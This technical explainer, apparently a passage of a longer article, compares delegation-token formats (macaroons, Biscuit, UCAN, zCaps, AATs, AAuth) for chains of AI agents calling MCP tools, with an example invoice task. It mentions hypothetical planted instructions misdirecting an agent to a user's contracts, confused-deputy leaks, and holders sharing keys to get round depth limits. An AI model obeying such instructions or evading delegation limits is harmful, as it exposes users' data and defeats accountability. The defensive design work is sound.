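A server needs the shared key *K* to check a macaroon, and anyone with *K* can make one, so *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes every verifier as a potential forger. This is harmless when the file server checks only its own macaroons, but it rules out letting another company check them. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who intercepts one can use it within its caveats, as the mailing-list post *Non-bearer macaroons* points out.

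### What signatures add

Biscuit, UCAN and zCaps replace the keyed hash with public-key signatures. Each holder uses a private key to sign the grant it passes on, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. A gateway or another company can therefore verify the whole chain of grants.

Biscuit is the closest of the three to a macaroon. Its holders append signed blocks of restrictions in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, so the verifier needs a logic engine. Niyikiza notes that developers commonly use Biscuits as bearer tokens.

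UCANs (User-Controlled Authorization Networks) and zCaps (Authorization Capabilities) are signed certificates. Each certificate names the public key of the party that may use it, and that party must sign its requests, so a thief who copies only the certificate can't use it. The chain of certificates starts with the resource's owner rather than an authorization server. In the invoice task, the user's software would sign the first certificate for the invoice agent, and the agent would sign the second for the helper.

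The formats differ in how a holder narrows the resource. A zCap has a target address and a list of allowed actions, and its holder can narrow the target by extending the address. An agent with a zCap for `https://files.example.com/invoices` could give the helper one for `https://files.example.com/invoices/118`. This suits a web service in which each file has its own address, but in MCP every call to the file server goes to `/mcp`.

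KYA-OS, a version of zCaps with its own rules for MCP, avoids the problem by giving the whole server one identifier that stays the same along the chain. But a holder can narrow a grant to one file only through the name of an action, such as `read-invoice-118`, which has the same difficulty as scope strings. KYA-OS also has a standard restriction on amounts, so it could limit a payment helper to $100, but it could not limit the helper to paying only Bob.

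UCAN fits tool calls better because it has commands with arguments. A certificate for the command `/files` also covers `/files/read`. The certificate's policy can limit the arguments, so the helper's certificate could require the path to be `invoices/118.pdf`. The file server and whoever writes the certificate still have to agree on what the command and its arguments mean, since UCAN doesn't standardize them.

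Prakash objects that UCAN's capabilities can't express conditions and that its nested tokens grow quadratically with the length of the chain. Neither criticism seems to apply to the version that Zagidulin and Caballero evaluated, which has policies on arguments and lets a certificate refer to its parents by hash instead of containing them.

### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza's June 2026 draft adds this kind of narrowing to OAuth. An authorization server issues a root Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT) to the invoice agent, which can then make child tokens without contacting the server. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, the company behind the reference implementation.

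An AAT lists the tools its holder may call and can constrain each argument, using the structured objects of RFC 9396. If the root token allowed `read_file` without restrictions, the agent could sign this child for the helper, shown here with some fields omitted:

```
{
  "iss": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:jwk-thumbprint:sha-256:KAKn...",
  "exp": 1796470200,
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 1,
  "par_hash": "n4bQgYhM...",
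  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "rAl9..."}},
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "read_file": {
        "path": {"constraint_type": "exact",
                 "value": "invoices/118.pdf"}
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The issuer field contains a fingerprint of the invoice agent's public key, and `cnf` contains the helper's public key. The hash in `par_hash` ties the child to a specific parent. The two depth fields are equal, so the helper can't make a valid child of its own.

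Other constraints can require a number within a range or a value from a list. If a token constrains any argument of a tool, the server must refuse calls that omit a listed argument or include an unlisted one. It must also refuse any call subject to a type of constraint it doesn't recognize.

The helper presents the root and the child together. The file server, or a gateway in front of it, then makes these checks:

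1. The authorization server signed the root, and the key named in the root signed the child.
2. The child's hash matches this root. An agent may hold similar tokens for two tasks, and the hash stops anyone from attaching a child to the wrong one.
3. The child expires no later than the root and stays within its depth limit.
4. The child permits nothing that the root doesn't.
5. The call's tool and arguments fit the child's constraints.
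6. The helper has signed this particular call.

For the fourth check, let *C(T)* be the set of tool and argument combinations that a token *T* permits. The draft requires *C(child)* ⊆ *C(parent)*, the same kind of comparison that Xu made between sets of scopes. A server usually can't list every possible argument, so it compares the constraints by fixed rules. For example, a child's range must lie within its parent's range, and its list may contain only values on its parent's list.

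If no rule covers a pair of constraint types, the server must reject the chain, even when the child is narrower. Suppose a root allows payments from $0 to $500, and a child allows only $100 or $200. The draft has no rule for a list under a range, so the agent would have to make two tokens, each for one exact amount.

If the parent constrains some of a tool's arguments, the child must constrain exactly the same ones. For example, if a parent constrains only the payee of `send_payment`, any call that includes an amount is invalid under the parent, so a child that added a constraint on the amount would permit calls the parent forbids. An issuer who wants holders to be able to limit the amount later must list it from the start, with a wildcard that accepts any value.

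For the last check, the helper signs a statement containing the token's identifier, the tool's name, the arguments and the time. A DPoP proof would cover only the request's HTTP method and URL. A thief who copied the helper's statement could at most repeat the same call within about a minute. For payments and other irreversible actions, the server must also record the statements it has received and reject repeats.

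An AAT still doesn't limit how many times its holder may act. A payment helper with a token for $100 to Bob could sign a new statement and pay him again. A valid chain also doesn't show that the invoice agent narrowed its grant to the right file. If a planted instruction made the agent name one of the user's contracts instead of invoice 118, the child token would pass every check. Niyikiza acknowledges that a misdirected agent can narrow a token in ways that help an attacker.

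The draft would also need work before MCP could use it. It doesn't specify how to send a chain to a server. MCP puts access tokens in headers, and a single token is typically 1 to 4 kilobytes, so even a short chain often exceeds the header size limit in common web software. AATs also omit the user's identity, because the holder's key determines who may use the token. A file server with many customers would need another way to tell whose `invoices/118.pdf` the token covers.

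### The reply from the OAuth working group

On 15 June, Niyikiza presented the draft on the OAuth working group's mailing list and asked whether the problem was in scope. Madden (2026) replied the same day, liked the idea and asked why Niyikiza hadn't used macaroons. Adding a caveat to a macaroon replaces its tag, so the recipient can't recover the broader grant. An AAT's parent token stays valid, and the helper receives it as part of the chain. Madden asked what would stop a recipient from replaying that parent token to another agent.

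Niyikiza answered that the helper would need the invoice agent's private key to use the parent token. The design doesn't use macaroons because it is meant for chains that cross organizations, where the verifier shouldn't need a shared secret. Parent tokens stay valid so that an agent can make tokens for several helpers and keep working itself.

However, Niyikiza conceded that AATs lack this protection, which macaroons have, and promised to add the comparison to the draft. The difference matters if an attacker breaks into the invoice agent after it has narrowed its own grant. With a macaroon, the agent could have erased the earlier tags, leaving nothing broader to steal. An AAT agent could get a similar result by issuing the narrower token to a new key and destroying the old key, but the draft doesn't require this.

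A single reply does not establish the working group's position. In June, the proposal was an individual draft with no formal standing, and that version expires on 17 December 2026.

### Speed and size

Signatures take more computation than keyed hashes, and longer chains have more signatures to check. Prakash measured this overhead for the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which uses Biscuit for chains of agents that communicate over MCP and A2A. At each step, the agent adds a signed block that identifies both parties, narrows the permissions and states a purpose. The last agent can add a block that records the result and the cost.

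Checking a token for a single step took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Chains of five steps took less than a millisecond. On a working MCP server, AIP added 0.22 milliseconds compared with no authentication. In a system of several agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The model is so much slower than the signature checks that speed is a weak argument against signed chains.

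Each step added 340 to 380 bytes, so five steps would add less than 2 kilobytes, about the size of one typical AAT. AIP also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, including attempts to exceed the permitted number of steps. An attack that made an agent misuse a permission it held would pass any check of this kind.

### How the Decentralized Identity Foundation rates the formats

Zagidulin and Caballero's survey is a release candidate that its working group approved on 17 November 2026, but the foundation's steering committee has not yet approved it. The survey's criteria adapt Marc Stiegler's list of what people expect from sharing. They omit speed of delegation and the ability to combine grants, and add resistance to confused deputies and the ability to express policies. The last criterion in the table is optional.

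| Criterion | OAuth 2.0/2.1 | AAuth | UCAN | zCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on part of a grant | only through the authorization server | partial | yes | yes |
| Telling an agent from the person or company behind it | yes, but weaker if the client uses a shared secret | yes | partial | partial |
| Resisting confused deputies | partial | yes in three of four modes | yes | yes |
| Expressing policies | partial | partial | partial | partial |
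| Delegating a grant onward | partial | yes | yes | yes |
| Working across organizations | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Revocation by the holder or someone else in the chain | partial | partial | yes | yes |
| Proof that the requester holds a key | optional | yes | yes | yes |

OAuth gets a "partial" rating on confused deputies because a token for one server, together with the address in the request, behaves like a capability in practice. This rating is generous for MCP, where the address identifies only the server and not a specific resource such as invoice 118.

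In their survey, Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that certificates like UCANs and zCaps are the only viable basis for delegation between agents. Their criteria favor that answer, since most come from a capability researcher's list, and the survey's contributors include Alan Karp, another capability researcher. But Zagidulin and Caballero acknowledge that both formats have a field for restrictions without a standard vocabulary for it, and that developers of deployed zCaps leave the field empty. They recommend filling it with a policy language such as Cedar, so that a delegator could prove in advance that a child certificate's restrictions are at least as tight as its parent's.

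### When one capability covers several files

Using a capability format doesn't guarantee protection against confused deputies. In the foundation's companion report, Bucci and colleagues warn that the problem returns when a delegation covers several resources, because the holder must then name the resource separately in each request.

Suppose the helper works for two agents and has one certificate for invoices 118 and 119. The first agent is allowed to see only invoice 118. If it asks the helper to summarize invoice 119, the helper's certificate covers the request, and the first agent learns what the invoice contains. The helper is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

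Bucci and colleagues' remedy is a new certificate for just the file needed. This works when the helper itself decides which file to read, but it wouldn't prevent the leak here, because the first agent asked for invoice 119 and the helper would make a certificate for it. To prevent the leak, the first agent must supply the certificate with its request. It has none for invoice 119, so it couldn't make the request.

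### The case for keeping a server involved

In AAuth, a draft by a co-author of OAuth, agents sign their requests, as they do with UCANs and zCaps, but a Person Server chosen by the user handles consent and tracks each task, which AAuth calls a mission. If an agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's requests go through its parent, which can refuse or narrow them. But when one independent agent calls another, the second gets its own grant from the Person Server, and that grant can exceed the first agent's.

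AAuth deliberately omits the subset rule. The Person Server evaluates each step against the mission, an approach the draft calls "more flexible than algebraic attenuation rules." Suppose the helper is an independent agent that must check Bob's account number in a supplier register, which the invoice agent can't read. The invoice agent can't pass on access it doesn't have, so if every grant had to come through it, someone would first have to give it access to the register that it doesn't otherwise need. Under AAuth, the Person Server could give the helper access directly.

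A capability system can handle this too, because its subset rule applies only to what the invoice agent passes on. The register's owner could give the helper a separate capability, and the helper would use each capability for the thing it names. The two approaches differ in who decides that the helper should see the register. AAuth leaves this to a server with information about the whole task, which is attractive when nobody can predict what access the agents will need. But the user has to trust that server, it must be online whenever an agent needs a new grant, and AAuth doesn't specify how it should decide.

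Revocation is another reason to keep a server involved. If the user cancels the invoice task, a Person Server can end the mission and refuse all further token requests. Tokens already issued still work until they expire, which takes an hour in the draft's examples. Niyikiza's draft has no revocation and relies on short token lifetimes instead. Niyikiza considers this limitation inherent in letting agents delegate offline.

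Anyone in a chain of zCaps can cancel every grant further down the chain by sending a revocation to the server that holds the resource. Every delegated zCap must expire, so the server doesn't have to store revocations forever. UCAN treats revocation as a command but doesn't specify how revocations should be distributed. In each case, the file server has to receive the revocation before it can refuse the helper, and no system in the survey defines what happens if the network fails first.

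Users also need to know whom to hold responsible for misuse. Bucci and colleagues argue that an agent that exists for a few seconds can never be the responsible party. They compare an agent's identifier to a car's identification number, which is little use to someone whose car has just been hit. A chain of signed grants helps because each party knows whom it delegated to. The user can hold the invoice agent's operator responsible, and that operator can in turn hold whoever runs the helper responsible.

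UCANs and zCaps score only "partial" here because a public key doesn't reveal whether it belongs to an agent or a company. KYA-OS identifies a responsible party from the first certificate in the chain. But Bucci and colleagues doubt that tracing responsibility will deter agents, because agents don't fear punishment. They also think it seems unfair to blame someone whose innocent prompt led to harm.

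### Keeping keys away from the model

If a language model can't keep a secret, signing keys are no safer in its context than bearer tokens. Zagidulin and Caballero reply that more predictable software outside the agent should hold the keys. In the companion report, Karp proposes an Agent Policy Enforcer, a program without AI that keeps all the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the strictest version, all the agent's messages pass through the enforcer, which can block dangerous ones. An MCP client already does part of this job by attaching the access token for the model. The formats don't require keys to be kept outside the agent. By default, KYA-OS lets the agent's own process hold the key, and the UCAN and zCap specifications don't specify where it should be held.

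As with DPoP, keeping the key safe prevents theft but not misuse. Misuse is limited here because the helper's grant covers only invoice 118. If a planted instruction made the helper ask for a contract, the enforcer would have no certificate that covered the request.

All these tokens are still data, which anyone can copy and send anywhere. A thief needs the key as well as the certificate, but a willing holder can share the key, carry out requests for someone else, or sign a new certificate for any public key. An AAT's depth limit blocks only the signing of new certificates. Bucci and colleagues consider such limits counterproductive, because a holder who can't delegate openly will share the key or forward requests, and the log will then show the wrong party.
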